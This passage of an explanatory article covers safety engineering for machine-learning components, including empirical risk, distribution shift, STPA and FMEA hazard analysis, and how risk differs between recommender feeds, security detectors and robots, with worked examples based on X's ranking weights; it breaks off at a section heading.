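# Safety engineering for AI in online services, security devices and robots

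## Safety engineering and learned systems: the background

Safety engineering is the practice of designing and running technical systems so that they do not harm people, property or the environment. It developed around machines such as aircraft and nuclear reactors, whose designers can specify what each part must do and test whether it does it. Its safety record is good. At the 2022 accident rate, a person taking one commercial jet flight a day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee's study of how the discipline deals with machine learning.

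Machine learning produces learned components, which are system parts whose behaviour comes from data rather than written rules. Developers collect examples, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. Companies now use learned components to order social media feeds, raise alarms about guns and faces, and move robots near people. How much of the older discipline of safety engineering applies to these components is still an open question.

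### The basic terms

A harm is an unwanted outcome serious enough to count as a safety matter, such as a burnt hand but not burnt toast. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of a firm repairing a roof, where the hazard is that workers could fall from the steep, bare edges and the harm is a worker's death. The analysis has a boundary because engineers look for hazards in what they can control. The firm can put up fences on the roof it is repairing but not on the neighbour's, and it can't control the wind.

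Risk is expected harm, calculated by multiplying the probability of harm by its severity. Suppose an icy doorstep causes a fall on one winter morning in 200, and each fall costs £1,000 in treatment and lost work. The risk is £5 a morning. Grit that halves the chance of a fall would reduce the risk to £2.50, as would a handrail that halves the damage from each fall. Epistemic uncertainty means not knowing the probabilities because of a lack of knowledge or data. Unlike a roulette player, who knows the odds, a walker who eats a mushroom they cannot identify does not know the chance of being poisoned, though an expert could have told them.

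A safe state is a condition in which the system no longer endangers anyone. A lift is in a safe state when it has stopped between floors and its brakes are holding it. An airliner at cruising height cannot easily reach one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a landlord might make a simple safety case that a gas boiler is fit to heat a flat for another year, using an inspection report and a tested carbon monoxide alarm as evidence.

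The word "acceptably" matters because no system is free of risk. The National Academies committee counts a system as safe once its risk falls below the level that society tolerates. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) go further. Drawing on a general account of safety by Niklas Möller and colleagues, they define the safety of machine learning as minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harms. Low risk is enough for outcomes too mild to count as harms, but for harms, a low risk estimate is not enough if nobody knows how reliable the probabilities behind it are.

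### Why a low average error does not establish safety

Standard machine learning aims at something narrower, which the field calls empirical risk minimisation. Write h for the model, x for an input such as a camera image, and y for the right answer. A loss function L gives a number for how wrong the output h(x) is. With m training examples, the algorithm looks for the model that has the smallest average loss:

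Rₑₘₚ(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + L(h(x₂), y₂) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Developers want to minimise R(h), the expected loss over the cases that will arise in use, each weighted by how often it occurs. They do not know those frequencies, so they minimise the average loss over the training sample instead. The theory that justifies this substitution assumes that the training cases and the later cases come from the same distribution.

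A train door might use a camera and a learned model to judge whether anyone is in the doorway. In an illustrative case, the developers train the model on 10,000 images, 20 of which show small children, and count a loss of 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. The model wrongly judges the doorway empty in all 20 images of small children, so the door closes on every small child. It is right about the other 9,980 images, so its average loss is only 0.002 and its accuracy is 99.8 percent.

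A learning algorithm can lower its average loss by giving up accuracy on a few unusual examples to gain it on many common ones. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that where there are no training examples, the model's output depends entirely on assumptions built into its form. They add that a low expected loss is a poor guide to how a system will perform if it makes only a few decisions, because errors in a short run can far exceed the long-run average.

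If the same door is used on a line that serves a primary school, where small children appear in 5 percent of images, the error rate rises from 0.2 to 5 percent even though the model has not changed. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies committee describes the same problem in medical imaging, when a hospital serving veterans or a rural population adopts a system trained on a university hospital's patients. Training in simulation can also cause it, as can a coincidence in the data. One classifier, meant to tell bears from dogs, relied on the snow in the background. Statisticians can correct for a shift they can describe, but often nobody can describe the new distribution in advance.

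The loss may also fail to measure how much each error harms people. In the example, re-opening the door needlessly delays the passengers by a few seconds, while closing it on a child may break an arm, yet each error counts as 1. A model that re-opens the door needlessly 20 times has the same average loss as one that closes it on 20 children. Developers can fix this part of the problem by giving the more harmful error a heavier weight, or by setting a separate accuracy target for each situation according to the possible harm, though weights do not help with situations that nobody foresaw.

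Even on familiar data, learned models fall far short of traditional safety targets. The National Academies committee compares an error rate of 5 percent on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, with critical subsystems whose failure rates engineers can hold below one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because a mislabelled photograph and a failed subsystem are different events. But a model with a thousandth of that error rate would still miss the target by a factor of 50,000. The committee concludes that closing the gap through statistical learning alone is essentially impossible, so the rest of the system has to compensate for the model's errors.

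### Four strategies for parts that will sometimes be wrong

Engineers have long protected people from parts they cannot fully trust. Möller and his colleague Sven Ove Hansson grouped these methods into four strategies, and Varshney and Alemzadeh looked for a machine learning counterpart to each.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, for example by building an airship that does not use hydrogen. In machine learning, developers can require a model that people can read and exclude inputs that do not cause the outcome. IBM built a readable model to predict which employees would resign. Its rules showed that some predictions relied on contracts that bound the staff of an acquired company for a fixed period, a pattern that would not last. Varshney and Alemzadeh argue that fitting an explanation to an opaque model afterwards does not make the design inherently safe,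 because the explanation is not the rule that produces the predictions. Requiring a readable model is most limiting in vision, where large neural networks perform best but engineers cannot inspect their internals for gaps.

Safety reserves leave room for error. For example, a rope that holds 1,000 kilograms and carries 200 has a safety factor of five and a safety margin of 800 kilograms. Let θ stand for whatever the developers do not know about a model's conditions of use, such as the share of children among the passengers, and let R*(θ) be the lowest risk any model could reach if the developers knew θ. Robust training then chooses the model h that minimizes the largest value of R(h, θ) − R*(θ), or of the ratio R(h, θ)/R*(θ), over all the values of θ under consideration. The same idea can limit unfairness, for example by requiring that the risk of harm to a protected group be at most 5/4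 of the risk to everyone else. However, the National Academies committee warns that a single model built to withstand every shift may be extremely conservative and perform poorly.

A system with safe failure, such as an electrical fuse, stays harmless when it stops doing its job. A classifier can do something similar through a reject option, which withholds the answer when confidence is low and passes the case to a person. Developers usually measure confidence by how far a case lies from the boundary between two answers, but that distance means very little in regions without training data. Varshney and Alemzadeh would therefore send any rare combination of features to a person, whatever the measured confidence. Human review takes time, so a machine that must act within milliseconds can only stop.

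Procedural safeguards are measures outside the device, such as audits, staff training and posted warnings. For learned systems, the two authors propose opening the training data to outside inspection, since published code reveals only part of what determines a model's behaviour. They also propose designing development tools that warn non-specialists about mistakes in setting up data and tests. They call their list of techniques "far from fully developed".

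### Finding the hazards: STPA on a train door

All four strategies assume that someone knows what to guard against. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for the ways a system can reach a hazard. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed one widely used form, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe in a handbook. STPA treats safety as a matter of control, in which a human or automated controller gives commands, a process responds, and the controller receives feedback. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) demonstrates the method on an automatic train door.

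The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent. On this train, a passenger might fall out, a door might strike someone as it closes, or people might be stuck in the carriage when they need to escape. Thomas derives three hazards from these losses: the doors close on a person in the doorway (H-1); the doors open when the train is not in a station or not lined up with a platform (H-2); and people cannot get out in an emergency (H-3). Negating each hazard gives a requirement, such as "the doors must not close on a person".

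Next they draw the control structure. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* gives a version for this door in which a controller can command the door to open, to close, or to stop opening or closing. Sensors report the door's position and any obstruction, and other inputs give the train's motion and position and an emergency signal. The controller also has a process model, which is its representation of the current situation, and any entry in it can be "unknown".

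In the third step the analysts take each command and ask how it could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four ways, and for the door they yield cases such as these:

| How the command goes wrong | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No "open" command after a fire alarm in a stopped train | H-3 |
| Given when it is dangerous | "Close" while someone stands in the doorway | H-1 |
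| Too early, too late or out of order | "Open" before the train has reached the platform | H-2 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | "Open" ends with the gap too narrow to climb through | H-3 |

The last step is to ask why any of this would happen. The obstruction sensor might have broken, or a learned component might be able to answer only "person" or "no person". Because that component cannot report "unknown", the controller may close the door based on a guess, even when every part is working as built. The exercise also reveals a conflict in the requirements. If a train stops in a tunnel with smoke in the carriage, opening the doors breaches H-2 and keeping them shut breaches H-3. The door therefore has no single safe state, and its designers must decide which requirement takes priority.

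Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from American weapons programmes of the 1940s, starts from individual parts. The analyst lists the parts and records how each could fail, the cause and the effect. An extended version adds severity and probability. A typical entry in Thomas's worksheet describes a valve stuck closed by dirt or corrosion, with no water as the effect, catastrophic severity and low probability. FMEA works well for the reliability of physical parts, but it considers only one failure at a time and misses accidents in which no part fails. Leveson and Thomas cite the Mars Polar Lander. Engineers knew that its leg sensors would give false signals as the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

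This kind of trouble can arise in learned systems in many ways. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) applied STPA to the scores that American doctors and pharmacists use to judge a patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs. The programmes that use these scores aim to prevent addiction and overdose deaths, but the scores target the diversion of drugs to illegal use. A score could therefore predict diversion accurately while deaths rose. The team worked from public manuals without access to a real scoring system, so it identified a hazard but did not measure any harm. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses STPA for a breast-screening robot on the similar grounds that parts that work properly can still interact unsafely.

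It is hard to say how much better STPA is than its rivals. Leveson and Thomas, its leading advocates, report that in every comparison made, it found all the scenarios the older methods found, and more, at lower cost. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe it as labour-intensive and dependent on scarce experts. In their own trial on a hiking-trail recommender, a language model did much of the listing, and they merged the resulting 1,159 hazards into 50. STPA is also a worst-case method. It identifies the events designers must prevent but does not estimate how often they would happen, and a safety case needs both. As *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues, without a systematic search nobody can be highly confident that the case covers every significant risk.

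### What the National Academies found missing

The National Academies committee attributed much of the difficulty to a divide between machine learning researchers and safety engineers. The two groups have different methods, standards and cultures, and the committee found that they interacted very little. It thought that machine learning researchers seemed ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining all the risks, and that companies had already put systems into public use without ensuring that they were safe.

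The technical gap begins with the specification, because a learned component has an inevitably incomplete set of examples where a conventional part has a written description of what it must do. The National Academies committee therefore wants developers to divide the conditions of use into scenarios, specify how much data each scenario needs and how varied it must be, and have a separate team collect the test data. It also wants each component to report well-calibrated uncertainty (when it gives a probability of 99 percent, it should be right 99 percent of the time) and to raise an alarm on unfamiliar inputs. The committee concedes that engineers can test such an alarm only on novelties they already have, and cannot check before deployment whether those resemble the ones to come.

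Testing is the other major weakness. Mathematical proof of a network's behaviour works only on networks far smaller than those in current vision systems, and most evaluation measures only a model's accuracy on its own task. The National Academies committee found little in the research literature, standards or engineering practice on evaluating a whole system where it is used. It lists ten research gaps and calls for a new engineering discipline that draws on both safety engineering and machine learning. The committee studied machines that act on the physical world, so its findings apply most directly to robots, which already have safety standards, and less directly to software that affects people through what they read and watch.

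Learned components now raise safety questions in three very different settings. Online services use them to choose what each person sees or to converse with users. Varshney and Alemzadeh largely left such uses outside safety, and any harm tends to build up slowly across a very large number of users. Security devices use learned components to detect weapons and recognize faces, and a mistake can bring armed police to an innocent person or let an attacker through. Robots use them to perceive and move, and an error can injure a bystander before they have time to step back.

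## What makes the risk differ between online services, security devices and robots

The safety of a learned component depends on where and how it is used. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) gives the example of a gun, which may be both reliable and safe when fired in an empty desert but is unsafe in a crowded mall, even though it is just as reliable there. Similarly, a model that recognises people in images can suggest names for holiday photos, alert a guard to a banned visitor, or stop a robot arm when somebody comes near, and the same error rate causes very different harm in each use.

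### Four conditions for control

Leveson sets out four conditions for controlling any process, which engineers call the goal, action, model and observability conditions. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, have or be a model of it, and be able to find out what state the process is in. A thermostat meets all four because it has a set temperature, a switch for the boiler, a built-in rule that the boiler warms the room, and a thermometer. If someone moves the thermometer to a cold windowsill, the room overheats even though every part still works.

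*Engineering a Safer Recommender System* (Liu and Dean, 2022) uses the four conditions to explain why recommenders are hard to make safe. It compares physical systems, where the controlled process is something like the motion of a car, with psychological systems, where it is a person's behaviour and state of mind. Its examples are an autopilot, which steers, accelerates and brakes a car, and "Up-Next", which recommends what a user should read next.

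The autopilot has a clear goal, which is to reach the destination efficiently without breaking traffic laws, and instruments can measure whether the car is doing so. Leveson's hazards for a robot that services the Space Shuttle's heat-shield tiles are also clear and measurable. One is the robot's base coming closer than a minimum distance to a person. Up-Next's objective, a click, is equally clear. But its safety constraint might be that recommendations must not make the user more depressed, and nobody has agreed how much worse a user would have to feel before it counted as an accident.

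In *First, do no harm*, Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026) try to write such a constraint into software. Their method, RankAid, reorders an existing recommender's list according to how vulnerable the user is at that moment, moving risky items down and therapeutic ones up. They report only a modest loss of ranking accuracy. But the method depends on a good estimate of vulnerability, which shifts much of the difficulty from defining the goal to observing the user's state.

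The effects of an action are also easier to determine for a car than for an online recommendation system. Engineers can predict how turning the steering wheel will change the car's path and check the result almost at once. A recommendation changes what a person sees in one app, but its effect on them is hard to isolate because they also talk to friends and use other apps.

A pair of equations makes the difference in the other two conditions clearer. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe a user in this way (the notation here is slightly simplified):

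xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, rₜ)

yₜ = g(xₜ, rₜ)

Here xₜ is the user's internal state at time t, rₜ is what the recommender shows, and yₜ is what the user does, such as clicking or scrolling past. The function f gives the user's next state, and g gives the behaviour that the recommender can record.

For a car, the state x includes position and speed, and physics supplies most of f, which describes how the state changes. Engineers can also build the car so that simple approximations remain accurate. For a person reading online, Liu and Dean doubt that anyone can say what x should contain. It might need to include only what the person wants at the moment, or also their mood and long-term goals. The form of f is unknown too, and probably varies from person to person. A model can still predict clicks, which are part of the observed output y, well enough to be profitable without capturing depression, which is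 part of x.

A system is observable if someone can work out its state, x, from the record of its measurements, y. Car designers choose how many sensors to fit, where to put them and how precise they should be, but Up-Next mostly receives clicks and reading times. If a nutrition student, a person planning a wedding and a person with an eating disorder each watch the same ten diet videos, they leave the same record. Liu and Dean give the real case of YouTube Kids, where a 2017 investigation found violent and sexual videos. The company had relied on viewers to flag bad material, but young children may not realise that a video is disturbing and may keep watching. It later switched to creators it had approved in advance.

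Chat services receive richer evidence of how users feel, since people often write about it. But *Affective AI Safety* (2026) points out that the user's emotional state directly shapes the next reply, which in turn affects the user. A harmful pattern can therefore develop much faster than in a feed.

Liu and Dean's contrast makes physical systems look a little simpler than they are. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses a fatal 2016 crash in Florida in which the driver was using Tesla's Autopilot. US investigators found that the car could not have recognised the vehicle in its path, and that its design let the driver stop attending to the road for long periods. A driver's attention is a psychological state, so a car that relies on a human backup is partly a psychological system. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that a surgical robot has far too many possible outcomes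 to list, let alone to judge how bad each would be. Engineers of physical systems can still usually name the states to avoid, which is a much smaller task than describing everything the machine should do.

### A security device acts through people

Security devices share features with both online services and robots. For example, a learned gun detector connected to a camera at a school entrance deals with physical objects, but it can only raise an alarm. What happens next depends on a guard, perhaps on police officers, and on the person they face.

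A buyer focused on finding guns can easily forget the safety constraint that the response must not injure or detain a harmless person. Dobbe describes a similar omission in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and had to give up their homes. In Dobbe's analysis, the system relied on illegitimate inputs, did not model how a false accusation affects a family, and had no safeguard against false accusations. The Dutch case involved benefit records instead of cameras, but in both cases software singles out a person and an authority acts on the result.

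The effect of an alarm depends on who responds to it. One guard might look at the image again, while another might call armed officers, who are hard to recall once they are on their way. So the designers need a model of the responders as well as a model of guns. For instance, they need to know how many alarms a guard can check properly in one shift and what the police will assume when they arrive. Dobbe adds that human controllers need a model of the software. For a guard, that means knowing how often the alarms are wrong and which harmless objects tend to cause them.

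Missed threats are harder to discover than false alarms in security screening. A bag scanner's false alarm comes to light when someone searches the bag, but a missed gun may leave no record unless its owner uses it. There may also be very few real cases to learn from. *Socially Responsible AI Algorithms* (Cheng, Varshney and Liu, 2021) describes a US National Security Agency project that used 80 features of each mobile phone user in Pakistan to look for terrorists, with only seven known terrorists in the data. The project picked out an Al Jazeera reporter who was covering Al Qaeda.

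More data does not help if the feedback is skewed. Predictive policing, for example, uses models to forecast crime. Dobbe notes that officers make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police heavily. Those arrests can become training data for the next model, and adjusting the model for fairness does not stop this feedback loop.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a classifier's performance) that relying on a person as the safeguard, such as a guard who checks alarms before anyone is harmed, often moves the blame without reducing the danger. They use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility when a larger system fails, such as a nurse blamed for not catching a chatbot's dangerous drug recommendation. People who only watch over automation also tend to become complacent and lose track of the situation,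 so a guard who has already dismissed 200 alarms caused by umbrellas may misjudge the next one.

### The three settings compared

The table describes typical cases: a large social media feed, a detector at an entrance, and a robot working near people. Individual products can differ a lot from these.

| | Online services | Security devices | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Users, and sometimes people those users affect | People wrongly flagged, or the victims of an attacker the device missed | Workers, patients and bystanders |
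| Severity per event | Usually negligible, occasionally grave | From a short delay to wrongful detention or death | From a bruise to death |
| Number of decisions | Billions a day on a large platform | Often thousands a day at a busy entrance | Many a second per machine, but far fewer machines |
| Time from error to harm | Usually weeks to years, sometimes one conversation | Seconds to hours | Milliseconds to seconds |
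| Is the harm visible? | Often not, even to the victim | A false alarm usually is; a miss may not be | Usually, and at once |
| Is it reversible? | A company can remove a post but cannot undo a lasting illness | Police can release a person but cannot undo an injury | Minor injuries heal; severe ones may not |
| Does someone try to defeat the system? | Yes, including spammers and click farms | Yes, anyone hiding a weapon or a face | Seldom in ordinary use |
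| Who can intervene? | Users, parents, moderators and the company | Guards and police | An automatic stop; people are often too slow |
| Safe state | No obvious one | None that protects everyone | Often standing still |

Harm is particularly hard to notice online. The Integrity Institute's *Filter Bubbles*, an entry in a catalogue of online harms, describes the victims of feeds that favour their existing ideas as "Unaware". People who have never seen other possible feeds have little reason to complain about their own.

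Deliberate manipulation also takes different forms. Online, it often targets the ranking. De Pasquale and colleagues mention click farms and bots, which fake early engagement to get a post more exposure. A person who wants to get a gun past a detector can choose whichever bag or angle works best, so a test on ordinary visitors may be weak evidence of how the device performs against an attacker.

Shutting a system down does not always make people safe. Turning off a gun detector stops its false alarms but also leaves it unable to find guns. A chronological feed removes the personalised ranking but can still contain harmful posts. A warehouse robot can usually stop safely, but a surgical robot may not be able to halfway through an operation. For surgery, Varshney and Alemzadeh list more suitable fallbacks, such as finishing the procedure without the robot, postponing the procedure or restarting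 the robot.

### The same risk with different evidence

Two settings can have the same expected harm but different evidence of it. Suppose, for illustration, that an online service has 100 million users, each with a one-in-a-million chance a year of suffering serious harm because of it, and that a manufacturer has 10,000 robots in use, each with a one-in-100 chance a year of seriously injuring someone. The expected total in each setting is 100 cases a year.

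100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100 cases a year

10,000 × 1/100 = 100 cases a year

If the cases are equally severe, the total risk is the same, although the yearly chance is 10,000 times as high for each robot as for each user. Investigators can readily trace each robot injury because it has a time, a place and a particular machine, and often a witness. Alemzadeh and other researchers, for example, used 14 years of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration to study the causes and severity of surgical robot incidents.

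Now suppose that the online harm is a hospital admission for depression, and that one user in 1,000 would be admitted in any year without the service. That makes 100,000 admissions a year, and the service adds 100. Chance alone would typically move the yearly total by about 316 (the square root of 100,000), so the extra cases would not stand out. A patient's notes might not show that the service was the cause, either.

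FMEA, the method that starts from individual parts, accounts for this difference through a detection score. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which analysts score severity, likelihood and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply them. By convention, failures that are harder to detect receive a higher detection score. Suppose the analysts give both systems 8 for severity and 3 for likelihood, but 2 for detecting robot injuries and 9 for detecting the online harm. The products are 48 and 216, so the online harm ranks first. These scores only rank problems for attention and do not measure expected harm.

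### Is ranking a safety matter?

Some researchers would leave most online ranking out of such an exercise. In the 2017 version of their paper, Varshney and Alemzadeh divided applications of machine learning into three groups. Cyber-physical systems, such as surgical robots and self-driving cars, combine computation with physical parts. In the decision sciences, people use models to help make important decisions, such as whether to grant parole or a loan. Data products, such as web advertising, media recommendation and spam filters, handle information automatically. Robots are cyber-physical systems, feeds are data products, and security devices are closest to the decision sciences, though a guard may have only seconds to decide.

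Varshney and Alemzadeh treat the first two groups as safety matters but generally not data products, partly because a poor recommendation has no immediate and severe human cost. They therefore do not count it as a harm. In their example, a person sees an advertisement for a lower-paying job instead of a higher-paying one and might have a worse life as a result, a consequence they call "delayed and only hypothetical".

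Their other reason was the scale of testing. Companies can train data products on billions of examples, run A/B tests that show different versions to different users, and average the results over millions or billions of clicks. The argument is that so much data leaves little epistemic uncertainty, so ordinary risk minimisation is enough. In *When it comes to machine learning, are safety and ethics the same thing?*, a talk at the Carnegie Council, Varshney applied the same reasoning to a web portal choosing a news story, and ended the talk by asking the audience whether the argument was missing something.

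The argument works well for many products. A bad film recommendation wastes an evening, and no robot maker could run a billion trials on the public. But systems-safety engineers define loss more broadly. Leveson defines an accident as any undesired or unplanned event that causes a loss its stakeholders find unacceptable. In one spacecraft project, these losses included failing to collect the scientific data. Hong and colleagues count polarisation as a possible loss, and *From Silos to Systems*, the paper with the roof repair example, counts the loss of anything the people affected value, not only life and property. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine learning, explicitly includes mental health problems that feeds contribute to.

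Leveson grades losses by severity, which addresses the objection that serious losses would lose their priority if every disappointment were a safety matter. For the Space Shuttle robot, the top level includes losing the crew and the lowest includes a minor injury. Analysts of an online feed could do the same, putting suicide at the top and leaving a wasted evening off the list. Still, a wider definition cannot settle the dispute by itself, because the two sides could agree on every fact and use the word "safety" differently.

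The disagreement about delay is more substantial. In control engineering, a time lag limits how quickly and how fully a controller can correct a disturbance. A recommender may show a user thousands more items before any harm becomes apparent, so delay calls for more careful design. De Pasquale and colleagues note that researchers have tried to optimise recommenders for long-term satisfaction instead of clicks, but sparse data and delayed feedback make this difficult.

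The harm may be hypothetical, but prevention always deals with harm that has not happened yet. *Safety III* (2026), a systems-safety paper, points out that hospitals introduce infection control without waiting for a crisis. The comparison is only partly fair, because hospitals know a good deal about how infections spread, while studies of social media and adolescent well-being have produced mixed results. Redesigning a feed also has costs, so its designers need some reason to think it can cause the harm in question. The two sides mainly disagree about how strong that reason must be.

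The job advertisement is a poor example of delayed harm. A 2019 study by Ali and colleagues, cited by Liu and Dean, found that Facebook's delivery of job and housing advertisements was biased by race and gender, partly because of the company's predictions of relevance. US federal law prohibits discrimination in both areas, so any unlawful discrimination would have happened when the advertisements went out, regardless of any later effect on people's careers. Varshney's later survey with Cheng and Liu cites advertisements for high-paying jobs reaching men more often than women as one example of how algorithms disadvantage people. It presents this as a matter of social responsibility.

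A different weakness of the argument from testing is that an A/B test can only compare what the company measures. In 2018 Facebook began to prioritize posts with long comments, hoping to encourage healthier conversation. Although few companies had more users to test on, internal reports that the *Wall Street Journal* later uncovered confirmed that the change had made the platform more toxic and divisive. Liu and Dean suggest that long comments may not have been strongly linked to anger during development, and became so only once people responded to the new ranking. Publishers also had a reason to adapt, and BuzzFeed's chief executive wrote of a "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

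That explanation is a conjecture based on news coverage. If it is right, more data from before the change would not have helped, because the change altered how people behaved. The data has another gap, according to De Pasquale and colleagues, because a user can click only on what the recommender shows. A missing click may therefore mean that the user never saw the item.

Averages over very large numbers can also hide rare harms. Suppose the online service in the worked example gave half its users a harmless version for a year. On average, there would be about 50,000 hospital admissions in that half and 50,050 in the other, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

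Varshney and Alemzadeh's conclusion therefore holds for data products whose errors affect only the quality of the service, such as software that chooses how much to compress a video, but not for a feed that might worsen a vulnerable user's illness. Regulators and juries have since treated some harms from platforms as real. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies, whose experience included recommenders, and asked for their first reactions to two safety engineering methods, STPA and FMEA. The interviews suggested that both methods could usefully structure work on social and ethical risks but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. The study did not test whether using them reduced harm.

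## How recommendation and chat services cause harm

A social media feed selects a few posts to show from millions of recent ones. Its software gathers candidate posts, predicts how the user will react to each one, turns the predictions into a score and ranks the posts by that score. It then records what the user does and retrains on the record. Most companies keep the details confidential, but X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed in several versions since 2023.

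### From millions of posts to one screen

The 2025 version of X's recommendation software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts each time a user opens the feed, as Bekavac and Mayer found in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). Some come from accounts the user follows. According to the description that X (2026) published with a later version, the software finds the rest by using one model to turn the user's past activity into a list of numbers and another to do the same for every post, then fetching the posts whose numbers match best. This step can already create a hazard, because past activity may reflect an illness rather than an interest. Someone who has lingered over posts about extreme diets will be matched with more of them. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, points out in its position statement *Recommender systems and algorithms* that a post promoting self-harm is more dangerous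 to someone who is already unwell, and that suggestions of whom to follow can lead children to dangerous adults.

Next, a model estimates the probability of each of 15 actions, including a like, a reply, a repost, a pause to read, a click on "not interested" and a block. All 15 are things people do in the app. If a post upsets someone but they keep reading, the model may learn to predict more reading. X has removed its hand-written rules about what makes a post relevant, so relevance now depends mostly on the trained model. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from a German media research institute, argues that any bias towards populist or extremist posts is therefore in the model and can't be found by reading the code.

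The software then combines the predictions into a weighted sum:

Score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

P₁ is the predicted probability of the first action and w₁ is the number of points the company assigns to it. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. In 2023 a reply counted for 13.5 points, a repost for 1 and a like for 0.5, according to Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. As a worked example with invented probabilities, take an explanatory post with a 10 percent chance of a like, 2 percent of a repost and 1 percent of a reply, and a taunt with chances of 4, 1 and 4 percent:

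Explanation: 0.5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.205

Taunt: 0.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.04 = 0.57

The taunt ranks first, though the explanation would get more than twice as many likes. In August 2026 X cut the reply weight to 5. That change alone would still leave the taunt ahead, with a score of 0.23 against 0.12 for the explanation. The explanation would rank first only if a reply were worth less than about 1.3 points.

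More data can improve the predictions, but the company must still choose the weights according to what it wants from its feed. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) lists fifteen aims that a platform's recommendations may serve besides independent advice, from creating space for advertising to keeping users on the service. Payment can also affect the scores. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue badge by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies these boosts, but the prediction model still uses the badge as an input.

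Li and Gao see a hazard in ranking posts by a sum of reactions, because enough quick reactions can make up for a lack of considered ones. They class likes and reposts as quick, and replies and quotations as considered, since these take effort to write. They compared posts about the 2024 US election that had the same total engagement. Replies made up 33 percent of the engagement with posts that linked to low-credibility sites and 46.4 percent for high-credibility ones. They then simulated X's 2023 ranking. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. A rule that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations did reduce it. The study did not test the rule on a platform's real users, and some of the replies it classes as considered may be insults.

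After scoring the posts, the software sorts them and shows those with the highest scores. X's model scores each post independently of the others, which keeps the scores consistent and lets the company store them for reuse. A separate rule lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, but the published description includes no such rule for topics. Forty videos about fasting by forty different people could therefore all keep their full scores, and seeing all forty may be dangerous even if no single video is.

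The last two steps, logging and retraining, turn the user's responses into the next round's training data. People engage more with whatever is near the top of a list, so the logged responses partly reflect where the software put each post. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem of a recommender learning from responses to items that an earlier version of it chose.

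### How a small difference grows

A toy model makes the loop easier to see. Suppose that 10 percent of the posts in a feed are outraged in tone. Users engage with 12 percent of the outraged posts they see and with 10 percent of the rest. After each round of retraining, the feed shows the two kinds in proportion to the engagement they earned. If p is the present share of outraged posts, the next share is

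p′ = 0.12p / (0.12p + 0.10(1 − p))

The first round raises the share from 10 to 11.8 percent. The later rounds are simpler to follow through the odds, p/(1 − p), because each round multiplies them by 0.12/0.10, or 1.2. They start at 1 to 9, and after 12 rounds they are

(1/9) × 1.2¹² ≈ 0.99

which is almost even, so about half of the feed is now outraged. After 24 rounds the share is about 90 percent. Nobody's taste has changed, and nobody at the company has chosen outrage. Over the first 12 rounds total engagement rises from 10.2 to 11.0 percent, so an engineer who watches only that figure will think the feed has improved.

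This example leaves out several features of real feeds. People tire of repetition, and if that pushed engagement with outraged posts below 10 percent, their share would start to fall. Diversity rules can cap that share, and the supply of such posts may run out. Other omitted factors can increase it. A feed that sorts by score can turn a narrow lead into a much larger difference in exposure than the proportional rule allows, and people may acquire a taste for what they see often. The loop works just as well for jokes or useful advice, so whether it does harm depends on which kind of post gets the extra two points.

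Knott and colleagues cite a 2019 theoretical analysis by Google DeepMind in which the same process narrows what a user sees. They also cite evidence that people are slightly more inclined to share political messages that are morally charged, refer to an opposing group or contain falsehoods. They worry that repeated retraining could build on these small biases and lead some users towards extremism, but they stress that there is little public data on whether this happens. Experiments on real feeds are needed to measure the size of the effect, because a theoretical result cannot establish it.

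### Three failures as control flaws

In a preliminary analysis, Liu and Dean trace three well-known failures to different conditions for control, which helps explain why no single remedy would have fixed all three.

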